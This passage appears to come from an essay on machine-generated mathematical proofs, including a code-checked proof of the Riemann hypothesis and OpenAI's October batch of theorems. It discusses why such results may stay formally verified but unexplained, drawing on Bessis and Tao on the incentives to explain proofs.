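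According to Vladimir Gubailovsky's Russian article *Как машины научились доказывать теоремы и навсегда изменили математику* (2026), Nature has reported that people can now check a proof faster than they can understand it. Torres records that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta had predicted this on the day the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was released, writing that if the code passed, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it.

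People will explain the Riemann hypothesis because it is famous, but they may not explain the theorems in OpenAI's October release. Most of these came from a single prompt, and the papers name only "OpenAI" as their author, so there is often nobody to ask how the argument came about. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, David Bessis (2026) describes the same problem on a small scale among humans. He announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a talk, as a remark, and never wrote down the proof. He hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining. Otherwise, many of the October theorems could remain certified but unexplained because nobody would gain much by explaining them.
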